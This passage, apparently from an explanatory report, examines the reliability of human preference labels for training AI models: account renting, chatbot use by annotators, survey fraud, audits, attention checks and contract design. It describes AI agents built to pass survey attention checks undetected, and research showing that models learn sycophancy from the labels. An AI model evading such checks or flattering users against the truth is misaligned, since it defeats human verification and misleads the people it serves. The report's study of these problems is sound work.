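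It is unclear whether rented accounts produce worse labels. One applicant told the reporters that suspensions mostly follow poor work, which would give people who rent accounts good reason to be careful, but the applicant was looking for a job and had a motive to say so. Older evidence points the other way. A 2020 analysis by Ryan Kennedy and colleagues of 38 studies on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, found that respondents who disguised their location gave particularly poor data. But survey respondents usually lose nothing by answering badly, whereas an annotation platform can stop sending work to people who label badly.

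How much a false identity matters also depends on the annotator's role. It matters little whether someone checking a mathematical proof is in Toronto or Nairobi. But if the developer wants to know what Canadians find offensive, even a careful and sincere label from Nairobi is bad evidence, because it is recorded as a Canadian's view. Renting accounts also makes track records less reliable. If three people take turns on 217's account, its 95 per cent record of careful work is an average across all three and may not reflect the work of the person who made a particular label.

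### When the annotator asks a chatbot

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (June 2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated how many Mechanical Turk workers were using AI to do their work. They paid workers a dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper to about 100 words, a task they chose partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. They collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. To identify the AI-written ones, they trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and 320 that ChatGPT wrote from the same instructions. The classifier labelled 99 per cent of test summaries correctly.

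The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46 per cent) as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 (33 per cent) as at least 98 per cent likely to be. The headline estimate of 33 to 46 per cent reflects only the choice between these two thresholds. Allowing for the small sample widens the range to between 20 and 61 per cent. Keystroke records support the method. Five workers typed their whole summary into the box, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it labelled ten as AI-written.

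A month later, the same researchers and others tested ways to prevent this in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023). They randomly assigned 720 workers on Prolific to nine versions of the summary task. They estimated AI use at 27.6 per cent among workers who faced no request or obstacle, and at 15.9 per cent among those who were directly asked not to use AI and saw the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Just asking workers to use their own words had no clear effect. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers whose submissions carried strong signs of AI use admitted it.

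Stopping workers from copying text can also destroy evidence. In a first round with 168 workers, the classifier flagged 55 per cent of summaries from people who had copied text and only 9 per cent from people who hadn't, so copying was a useful warning sign. Blocking it removes that sign and leaves the platform with the more determined users.

Both studies are now dated, and both concern writing. As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable estimate for preference labels. Such labels would be harder to study, because a choice between A and B contains no text for a classifier to examine. The incentive to use a chatbot also differs, because an annotator who only wants to save time can click at random, which is even faster. A chatbot is more useful to someone who has to pass quality checks or write a reason for each choice.

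The most recent evidence is anecdotal. Cox found that companies had dismissed several contractors from OpenAI projects for using AI. One contractor said that people do it "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught. A single project can include more than ten thousand contractors, so "tons" could be a small fraction or a large one. Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors. Mercor replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI. AllMind's *Scale AI’s Spam, Security Woes Plagued the Company While Serving Google*, a summary of reporting on Scale AI's internal documents, says that contractors on a Google project widely submitted gibberish and AI-generated work between March 2023 and April 2024, but it doesn't give a rate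 either.

Cox also obtained the instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work. Reviewers must not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because the tools "are not reliable". Instead they should judge the overall pattern, including repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and very quick completion. They also shouldn't tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

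A rough calculation shows how a detector could harm honest contractors. In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues tried GPTZero on ten ChatGPT summaries, and it caught six. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 contractors use AI, and that a detector catches 60 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It would flag 600 AI users and 450 honest contractors, so 43 per cent of those flagged would be innocent. Newer detectors may well be better, but human reviewers also make mistakes, and nobody has published their error rate. One contractor told Cox that when colleagues post an example and ask whether it is AI, "usually the answer is yes". Their agreement doesn't show how often they are right. Contractors who never learn why they are suspected can hardly contest the suspicion.

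Using AI doesn't necessarily make the work worse. In the prevention study, summaries that the classifier flagged as AI-written kept 40 per cent of the original's key terms, against 31 per cent for the rest. A chatbot may be better than a tired contractor at checking a medicine dose. But a developer who wanted a chatbot's opinion could ask for it directly, probably for less money. And if the label is meant to record what members of a community think, even a sensible choice by a chatbot isn't a member's view.

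Copied choices also stop annotators' errors from cancelling out. If nine people independently pick the better answer 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If all nine copy their answers from the same chatbot, and it is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, even though nine verified people signed the labels. Veselovsky and colleagues found signs of this sameness in the summaries they studied, where the AI-written ones scored 45.6 on a measure of homogeneity and the human ones 27.1.

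### When the supplier is the fraud

Companies that sell human judgements have a motive to cheat, as annotators do, because they can earn more by inventing some of the judgements. This has happened in the survey business, where clients also pay an intermediary for the answers of people they never meet.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Defendants Indicted in International Conspiracy to Bill $10 Million* describes charges brought in April 2025 against eight people over fabricated survey data. Prosecutors alleged that senior leaders at the market research company Op4G decided in 2014 to raise revenue this way, recruited "ants" to pose as genuine respondents for a nominal fee, and later moved the operation to a second company, Slice. They also alleged that the ants received instructions on how to answer screening questions and how long to spend on a survey, and that some defendants took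 large numbers of surveys themselves. At least three men have since pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, including Frank Hayden, one of those leaders, and Ryan Stoudt, whose plea the Department of Justice announced. The indictment alone does not prove the charges against the others.

According to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026), Kristen Tripphahn joined the survey firm Op4G as chief operating officer in February 2022, discovered about six months later that it was selling fake data, and became a whistleblower. By then the company had been doing this for about eight years, and its clients included hospitals and universities. It often mixed genuine answers with fabricated ones, which employees called "scrambling the eggs".

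David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had hired Op4G in 2020 for a survey on mindfulness. An FBI agent told him that not all of the company's data was fake, but that nobody could know how badly his own was affected. He discarded the data and collected it again. His main findings held, with slightly different numbers. Perhaps his original data contained few fakes, or perhaps the fakes were close enough to real answers not to matter, in which case statistical checks on the answers might have found little. Other researchers did not repeat their work. In June 2026, at the authors' request, a journal retracted a study of social media and young adults with cancer. The authors could not establish that their data was fraudulent but had lost confidence in their conclusions.

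Signatures would have done little for these clients. Op4G could have signed every response, and giving each respondent a key would not have helped much either. An ant who took one survey under their own name would be a real person who enrolled, held the account and did the task, but gave false answers. Proper identity checks might have caught an ant posing as several respondents, but Op4G would have run those checks.

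Clark and Wilson's separation of duties is a better remedy. A body other than the supplier could enrol annotators and issue their keys, and the developer could contact a random sample of annotators directly to ask about labels they supposedly made. Suppose 10 per cent of a supplier's annotators do not exist. If the developer picks 30 at random and insists on speaking to each, the chance that all 30 are real is 0.9 to the power 30, or about 4 per cent. The interviews would have to test whether people remember the work and can explain their choices, because someone could be paid to pose as an annotator.

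### One account per person

One person with many accounts can do on a small scale what Op4G's managers did when they filled in surveys themselves. Someone with twenty accounts gets paid twenty times and, where developers combine several labels on the same pair, gets twenty votes. Security researchers call these Sybil accounts. An ID check at sign-up makes them harder to create, but it leaves the platform holding a copy of everyone's documents, and it works only as well as the platform can spot forged and borrowed ones.

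Personhood credentials, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues described in 2024, are meant to limit each person to one account without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person who has no credential yet, then certifies a secret number on that person's device. When the person joins an annotation platform, the device hashes the secret number together with the platform's name, and the result serves as a pseudonym. The device also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential without revealing which one. If the same person tries to join again, the device produces the same hash and the platform refuses. A different platform gets a different hash, so the two cannot match their records.

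Such a system prevents one person from using forged documents to open twenty accounts, because each account needs a different person. But AlgorithmWatch's investigation suggests that plenty of people will lend their accounts for a share of the earnings, and they could lend a personhood credential in the same way. If a platform accepts credentials from three issuers, one person may also be able to get three accounts unless the issuers compare their lists, which would reduce privacy. People who cannot satisfy any issuer, perhaps because they lack papers, would lose access to the work. And if the credential hides where someone lives or what they studied, a developer who needs Canadians or doctors would need separate proof of those facts.

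### Records of the work itself

A developer needs evidence from the session to learn who did a particular task and whether they thought about it. *Proof of Process* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a format for such evidence, though the format was designed for documents. The paper is an Internet-Draft with no more official standing than Sharif's, and it was due to expire on 15 August 2026.

As the author writes, software on their computer saves a series of checkpoints. Each contains a hash of the text so far, a summary of the typing rhythm, and the result of a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps have to run one after another. The simplest version hashes a value, hashes the result, and so on. If a fast computer manages 10 million hashes a second, a chain of 300 million takes at least 30 seconds, and adding more computers doesn't speed it up. Each checkpoint builds on the last, so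 nobody can insert or remove part of the history without redoing everything after it.

Condrey sorts the claims that someone might base on these records into three classes. The cryptography proves the order of the checkpoints, the minimum time between them and the integrity of the chain. The typing patterns support only inferences, such as that one person probably typed throughout or that a block of text was pasted in. The third class is claims that the records do not support, including whether a human or an AI composed the text, whether anyone cheated and, without other evidence, who the author was. In the draft's abstract, Condrey goes further and says that a verifier can "cryptographically distinguish" human typing from algorithmic generation. The narrower list is more believable, because cryptography can protect a measurement of typing rhythm, but a person who retypes a chatbot's answer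 also has a human rhythm.

Choosing a preference label leaves much less to record than writing a document does. An annotator opens the task, perhaps scrolls, and clicks once. A delay function could show that at least 40 seconds passed between opening and clicking, but not that anybody spent them reading. Requiring a written reason would produce more typing to analyse, but also give annotators a stronger motive to ask a chatbot.

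Session records become weaker evidence once people know what the platform looks for. In the earlier batch, 80 per cent of labels are careful. Suppose 95 per cent of careful labels have an ordinary-looking record, with plausible timing and scrolling, and only 40 per cent of careless ones do. An ordinary record then raises the chance that a label is careful from 80 to about 90 per cent. If careless annotators learn to wait and scroll, so that 90 per cent of their records look ordinary, an ordinary record raises the chance only to 81 per cent. Op4G's ants, for example, were given instructions about how long to stay on a survey. Imitation still takes time, though, and an annotator who has to wait 40 seconds anyway gains less by not reading.

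### The cost to annotators

Platforms already collect some of this evidence, in much more intrusive forms. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Outlier's August 2026 monitoring notice allows it to capture workers' screens about once a minute on some projects, and sometimes to record video. The images can include other tabs, notifications and personal content. Scale AI says it deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and that the tool can't record webcams, microphones or unseen keystrokes. Automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, and in severe cases a single capture is enough.

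Someone who works 20 hours a week for 50 weeks produces about 60,000 captures. Even if the software wrongly flagged only one capture in 100,000, and errors were independent, about 45 per cent of such workers would face at least one false alarm within the year.

On 27 October 2026, the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law (noyb, *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*). The complaints concern trackers on workers' devices, repeated face checks, and requests for personal data that Scale AI allegedly never answered (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report, adds that researchers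 found up to 19 trackers, some of which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. The researchers could reconstruct a video of a whole work session from the resulting file.

Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate, and regulators had not ruled on them by early November. The company says it discloses its practices, contributors agree to them, and verification and monitoring protect against fraud, keep clients' material confidential and ensure accurate pay. But Popular AI points out that the screen-monitoring notice relies on the company's "legitimate interests" rather than on consent in the GDPR's sense. The law requires the company to weigh those interests against workers' rights. Contributors may refuse monitoring, but then they cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it.

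Some of these data are more useful than others for checking labels. Face checks give evidence about who holds the account, and screen captures may reveal a chatbot in another window. Sending page details to TikTok or LinkedIn, as the complaints allege, does not help a developer learn who made a label or how. Close observation might make the labels worse if annotators become less candid about sensitive topics.

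Condrey's design would collect much less. It keeps only hashes and timing summaries, which the writer's own computer produces, and omits the text and individual keystrokes. A platform could treat labels the same way and ask for a fuller record only when it had grounds for suspicion. But the developer would then have to trust evidence from a computer that the annotator controls.

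## Careless labels and how audits catch them

An annotator who has passed every identity check can still guess. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who judges each pair of answers carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. If careful judgements favour answer A 80 per cent of the time, an annotator with an η of 0.6 picks it with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 68 per cent. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn a score gap of 0.75 between the answers, instead of the 1.39 it would learn from careful labels alone. Giving each annotator a single η for all items is a simplification, because people tire and are probably more likely to guess when the answers are long.

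Pay per task makes guessing attractive. Suppose a platform pays 50 cents per comparison, and reading two answers properly takes two minutes while clicking at random takes five seconds. A careful annotator earns $15 an hour and a random one earns $360. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as common causes of poor labels and don't assume bad intentions, but they expect people to slip into random choices to save effort if nobody checks. Signing labels doesn't change this incentive, because the software signs careful and random labels alike and the platform pays 50 cents for each.

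### Questions with known answers

A gold question is a hidden test question with a known answer. If, as before, careful work passes one 95 per cent of the time and random guessing passes half the time, an annotator who is careful on 60 per cent of items and guesses on the rest passes with probability 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77 per cent.

A short test does not reliably separate annotators who are 95 per cent accurate from those who are 77 per cent accurate. With 20 gold questions and a pass mark of 17, a fully careful annotator passes about 98 per cent of the time, and one who guesses every answer passes about once in 800 attempts. But an annotator who is careful on 60 per cent of items still passes about 29 per cent of the time. Raising the pass mark to 18 cuts that to 13 per cent, but it also fails 8 per cent of fully careful annotators. With a longer test of 100 questions and a pass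 mark of 87, the partly careful annotator passes only about 1 per cent of the time, and nearly all careful ones pass. However, the platform then pays for 100 labels whose answers it already knows.

Gold questions also need a clear right answer, which many preference pairs lack. The platform has to pick pairs in which one answer is plainly worse, for example because it gives ten times the safe dose of a medicine. An annotator could pass by skimming for blunders and guessing whenever the answers are close, so a good score on gold questions may overstate how carefully the annotator labeled the other pairs.

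The answer key can be wrong too. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to sort uses of "they" in Reddit comments into plural, generic and specific singular. When "they" referred to "everyone" or "no one", many people chose generic, although the instructions classed those words as plural. Their feedback led Hartmann to revise the categories for future work. This affected only three items, and counting the generic answers as correct raised the average accuracy of the better annotators from 78.5 to 79.7 per cent. Still, a platform that withheld pay over those items would have penalised people for a reasonable reading of the task.

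### Attention checks and discarded workers

An attention check is an instruction hidden in the task, such as "choose the second option here", that somebody who isn't reading will probably miss. Survey researchers' long experience with these checks shows how easily people misread the results.

In 2022 Webb and Tangney reported that only 14 of 529 respondents on Mechanical Turk, or 2.6 per cent, had provided valid data. Most of the 529 never took part, as Cuskley and Sulik (2024) point out in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, though many readers took the figure as a verdict on the whole platform. Webb and Tangney turned away 193 as ineligible and another 136 for failing a quiz on the consent form, and 44 more gave up. Only 16 failed the attention checks, about 10 per cent of those who remained. In laboratory studies, 14 to 18 per cent of motivated or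 supervised participants fail such checks, and up to 28 per cent of unmotivated ones.

Webb and Tangney excluded nearly everybody else for their response times or for odd answers to open-ended questions. The survey could take 50 minutes and, by Cuskley and Sulik's estimate, paid about $6, so some of the odd answers may have come from bored people. *Too Anecdotal to Be True?*, another response, also blames the study's design. As a better guide to the platform's quality, Cuskley and Sulik cite a 2022 study in which about 40 per cent of unfiltered workers gave unacceptable data. That data did not necessarily come from bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says that apparent bots are often people in other countries who speak little English and want the money.

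Attentive people sometimes fail checks. If they fail each check 5 per cent of the time, 40 per cent of them will fail at least one of ten checks, but only 9 per cent will fail more than one. Cuskley and Sulik therefore exclude people only after a second failure, and they prefer methods that track patterns across many responses. Psychonomic Society's *Automatic detection of automatic response generators* describes one such method, in which Buchanan and Scofield flagged any response with at least two of five warning signs: few clicks, short page times, few of the answer options used, an even spread of answers, and a failed attention check. The method caught all the automated responses and 99 per cent of the low-effort ones, and wrongly excluded 2 per cent of the careful ones. Several of these signs help little with preference labels, where the annotator has two options and clicks once.

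Hartmann's recent study shows how a discard rate can overstate inattention. Hartmann recruited 41 crowdworkers who said they had English language skills, and discarded 23 of them. Because all 41 had to be paid, the cost per 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. Hartmann chose whom to discard in two cuts. Four of each person's 48 items required looking up the original Reddit thread and served as attention checks. Hartmann first excluded anyone who scored below chance on these four, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. The second cut would remove half of any group, however careful. The pool seems to have been the 41 crowdworkers plus seven local students, and 20 people survived both cuts. About 40 must therefore have survived the first, so only about eight failed the attention check.

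Some of the other 40 may still have been careless, because four items make a weak test. Someone who guesses among three categories gets at least two of the four right, and so passes, 41 per cent of the time.

### When software passes the checks

Attention checks also depend on software being unable to follow the hidden instruction. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers surveys as an invented person, with realistic reading times and typing errors. The agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

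Researchers disagree about how often such agents turn up in real surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, a letter that PNAS rejected, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that passing an isolated check is much easier than keeping a credible account on a platform that tracks its users over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that Prolific funded. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, but around 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outside researchers cannot verify this because Prolific has not let them use the detector.

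*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tried 12 tests on people who answered in person, to see how often humans fail them, and kept the five that worked best. Of these people, 2.4 per cent failed at least one of the five, but every commercial agent given simple instructions did. The failure rate on seven platforms ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk, although some of those failures could come from people who pasted in text. The most effective test measured typing patterns, and the ordinary attention check was not among the five.

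One expert who knew the tests in advance built an agent that the tests never caught. The agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone could make money this way. But the agent cost only about $17 an hour to run, and some annotation projects pay more than that. Preference labeling also involves no typing, so the best of the five tests would have nothing to measure.

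### Asking an expert or asking twice

Neither gold questions nor attention checks measure how careful an annotator is on ordinary pairs, where no answer is known in advance. A platform can have an expert label a sample of those pairs and count how often the annotator agrees with the expert. It can also show the annotator some pairs twice and count how often the two choices match, which Liu and colleagues call self-consistency monitoring.

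In the model, an annotator agrees with the expert on a share (1 + cη)/2 of pairs, where c depends on how clear the pairs are. If careful annotators pick answer A with probability p and the expert does so with probability q, then c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½). This gives c = 0.81 for a clear pair, where both probabilities are 0.95, and c = 0.16 for a close pair, where both are 0.7.

Repeated items follow the same formula, with c replaced by 1 − δ, where δ/2 is the chance that somebody who judges carefully both times still gives two different answers. If careful people repeat their choice 95 per cent of the time, δ is 0.1 and 1 − δ is 0.9, the values used in the table. The last column gives the rough number of items needed to tell the first annotator from the second with at most a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either one for the other.

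| Check | Always careful | Careful on 60% | Always guesses | Picks the worse answer on purpose | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question | 95% | 77% | 50% | 5% | 40 |
| Repeated pair | 95% | 77% | 50% | 95% | 40 |
| Expert review, clear pairs | 91% | 74% | 50% | 10% | 60 |
| Expert review, close pairs | 58% | 55% | 50% | 42% | 2,600 |

Expert review is bad at catching careless labels on close pairs because a careful annotator and a careful expert often disagree on such pairs, and their disagreements look the same as ones caused by random labeling.

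Liu and colleagues found the same problem in four public preference datasets. They took each pair's preference probabilities from the dataset or estimated them with a preference model, then calculated how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a fully careful annotator from one who is careful on, say, 80 or 90 per cent of items. For PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra, the expert would have to inspect between 100 and 500 labels to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. Skywork needed far fewer, because most of its pairs have a clear winner. These best-case figures assume the inspector knows exactly how people in general split on each pair. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly review would cover a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that could afford this could have its experts do the labelling, but would then need some way to check the experts.

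On two datasets, self-consistency monitoring, which repeats items, gave fewer errors than this best case for expert review over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest on PKU, where most pairs are close. Repeated items are generally more informative when 1 − δ is larger than the average c. With the figures in the table, they are slightly more informative than expert review on clear pairs and much more informative on close ones. Expert review would be more informative on clear pairs if careful annotators repeated their choices less than about 90 per cent of the time.

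How often careful people give the same answer twice is therefore crucial, but Liu and colleagues tried different values of δ without measuring it. When people disagree about a pair, one person's judgement of it probably also varies from day to day, so δ may be highest on the close pairs where expert review struggles. An annotator who reads both answers and has no real preference would look like one who chooses at random.

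The model also assumes that careless choices on a repeated item match only half the time. Somebody who always picks the longer answer will match every time without reading either answer, and somebody who remembers an earlier guess can repeat it. A consistently wrong annotator also passes a consistency test, as the 404 Media contractor would when picking the worst output on purpose, but in the table such a person fails almost every gold question. A platform needs both checks, because gold questions catch people who are reliably wrong and repeated items measure care on pairs that have no answer key.

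### From audit results to pay

Audits can catch careless labels only after they are made, but tying pay to audit results might prevent some guessing. At the speeds above, guessing on 1,000 comparisons saves an annotator about 32 hours, worth $320 if the annotator values an hour at $10. For pay to deter guessing, a careful annotator has to earn at least $320 more than one who guesses.

With repeated pairs, the careful annotator scores 95 per cent and the guesser 50, so pay has to rise by about $7 for each percentage point. With expert review of close pairs, the scores are 58 and 50 per cent, so each point has to be worth $40. If the platform audits 100 items, chance typically moves a careful annotator's score by about two points on repeated pairs, which changes their pay by about $15, and by about five points on expert review, which changes it by nearly $200. Most people dislike such swings,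 so the company would have to pay more overall to get them to accept the contract.

Liu and colleagues analyse two simple contracts. A *binary* contract pays a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing the audit, and a *linear* contract pays in proportion to the average audit result. They compare each with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful the annotator is. The gap is the value the company loses because it sees only n audited items. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a binary contract and 1/n for a linear one. Going from 100 audited items to 400 cuts the linear gap to a quarter, but the binary gap only to about 44 per cent. Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract can shrink the gap faster than 1/n.

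The binary contract does worse because its reward depends on a single pass mark. An annotator well above or well below that mark gains almost nothing from a little more care, whereas under a linear contract every additional careful judgement raises expected pay. Frick and colleagues had earlier found binary contracts to be the best kind, with a gap that shrinks exponentially, but they assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. Annotators can be careful on any share of their items, which makes neighbouring levels of effort hard to tell apart.

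Better checks help both contracts. Suppose the ideal annotator is careful on 90 per cent of items. With the figures from the table, a linear contract that uses expert reviews of close pairs needs about 90 times as many checks as one that uses repeated pairs to get equally near the ideal.

Liu and colleagues derived these results from mathematics and simulations and did not test the contracts on real annotators. The theory assumes that the company knows how burdensome the annotator finds effort, and that the annotator calculates the best response to the contract. Attitudes to risk also matter, because a linear contract would reach the ideal with even one audited item if annotators cared only about their average pay.

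Paying annotators based on audits also gives the platform a reason to mark harshly, which signatures can help prevent. If the platform signs and time-stamps a hash of its answer key before the work begins, it can't change the key afterwards to avoid paying a bonus. Once the platform reveals the key, annotators could check it against the hash.

### When the AI is nearly always right

Many labelling tools now show an AI's suggestion to the annotator, who can therefore do well on audits without any effort by accepting it. In Hartmann's study, the best AI model classified 94.5 per cent of the comments correctly, while the crowdworkers with self-reported English skills averaged 68.5 per cent. A crowdworker who copied that model would have ranked near the top. Copying would pass most gold questions, and it would also pass repeated items if the AI gave the same suggestion each time.

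In 2025 Bastani and Cachon described the problem this creates for pay. Suppose the company pays a reward for each correct label, and checking a suggestion takes 20 cents' worth of effort and always reveals any error. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, checking increases the chance of the reward by 10 percentage points, so the reward must be at least $2 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the reward must be at least $20, and at 0.1 per cent it must be at least $200. The company would pay this reward on almost every label, including those the AI got right by itself.

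Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the problem extends beyond this simple scheme. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct labels, and annotators care only about average pay, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. They also cover every scheme in which pay depends only on which labels are correct and never falls when more labels are correct, whatever bonuses or thresholds it uses. These schemes include ordinary gold questions and comparisons with other annotators. Their cost still grows without limit as the AI improves, but the proven minimum grows much more slowly, in proportion to log(1/p) for annotators who care only about average pay. When the error rate falls from 10 to 0.1 per cent, this minimum triples, while the cost of the simple scheme increases a hundredfold.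 No scheme is guaranteed to reach the minimum.

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors. On a small, random share of tasks, called sentinel tasks, the platform shows a wrong suggestion and pays a bonus to annotators who correct it. If 5 per cent of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $4, an annotator earns an average of 20 cents for checking a suggestion, enough to cover the effort. The platform pays at most 20 cents per task in bonuses on average, however accurate the AI becomes. In their formula, the benefit of effort depends on the share of sentinel tasks and the size of the bonus, not on the AI's error rate.

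Cheaper incentives don't by themselves make checking worth the money, though. If the AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time and each check costs 20 cents, a company pays $20 for every natural error it corrects. That may be worth paying for medicine doses but not for restaurant tips.

The scheme also works only if annotators can't recognise the sentinels. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's suggestions, which is easy at scale but may produce unnatural mistakes, or reusing real mistakes that annotators have already corrected, which look natural but are limited in number. Both methods need a known right answer, so for preference labels a sentinel would have to be a pair with a clear winner, such as one where the suggested answer contains a factual error. That would reward annotators for checking facts, but not for thinking about which of two sound answers is better.

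If annotators consult their own chatbot, the platform cannot plant errors in the chatbot's suggestions. In that case, Yin and colleagues fall back on adding tasks that the AI is known to get wrong, which may make the dataset less representative. Such tasks also become harder to find as chatbots improve.

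## Sincere labels that reward flattery

Careful annotators can also teach a model to flatter. Suppose a user writes that a double dose of a medicine works faster and asks the model to confirm it. Answer A warmly agrees, and answer B warns that a double dose is dangerous. Annotator 217 reads both, finds A supportive and convincing, and picks it. Annotator 218 sees that B is better but also picks A, having noticed that the client's reviewers mark down answers that contradict users.

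Annotator 217's label is sincere but inaccurate, while annotator 218's is insincere. Both labels would pass every signature and identity check, and both annotators would probably choose A if shown the same pair again. A gold question would detect either problem only if it offered a choice between a pleasant falsehood and an unwelcome truth, and the client's answer key marked the truth as correct.

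### A taste for agreement in human labels

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) searched existing labels for signs of the first fault. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of crowdworkers' choices, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, other things being equal. No feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning.

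The researchers also had five crowdworkers compare two answers to each of 266 misconceptions, one that convincingly agreed with the user and one that explained the mistake. The crowdworkers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was hard because they could not look anything up and the researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 flattering answers. But the flattery was aimed at somebody else, which probably made it easier to resist.

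Agreeing with a user is often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated users' valid claims from invalid ones in three datasets of human choices. Besides HH-RLHF, it used Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. An AI grader judged whether the claims were valid and scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92 per cent of 299 test items.

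The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

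Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since the preference is well above average for valid factual claims in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them. But they point out that a model trained on many valid claims could learn that agreement in general earns a reward.

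The figure of 23.4 for Chatbot Arena is the most worrying. It means that when users made invalid moral claims and one answer agreed with the user more than the other, the more agreeable answer won over 61 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that labels are most biased in this situation, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. They did not test this, and the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions.

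### How much flattery people like

Experiments in which people rate a chatbot have found a similar preference for flattery, within limits. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their actions or did not. In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more.

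Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. The version instructed to put accuracy first scored 3.66 out of 5 for respect, against 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 81.9 per cent of the time, the default version 59.6 per cent and the most sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or its tone.

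However, neither of the two sycophantic versions scored significantly better than the default, which was already quite agreeable. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated neutral or affirming answers above both critical and openly sycophantic ones. Annotators may therefore mark down gushing praise but still reward mild, unearned agreement, which is harder to spot. None of these three experiments used paid annotators following a client's instructions, who might be stricter.

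### From a slight preference to a flattering model

The results so far come from human choices, while most of the evidence on how such choices affect a trained model comes from measuring models.

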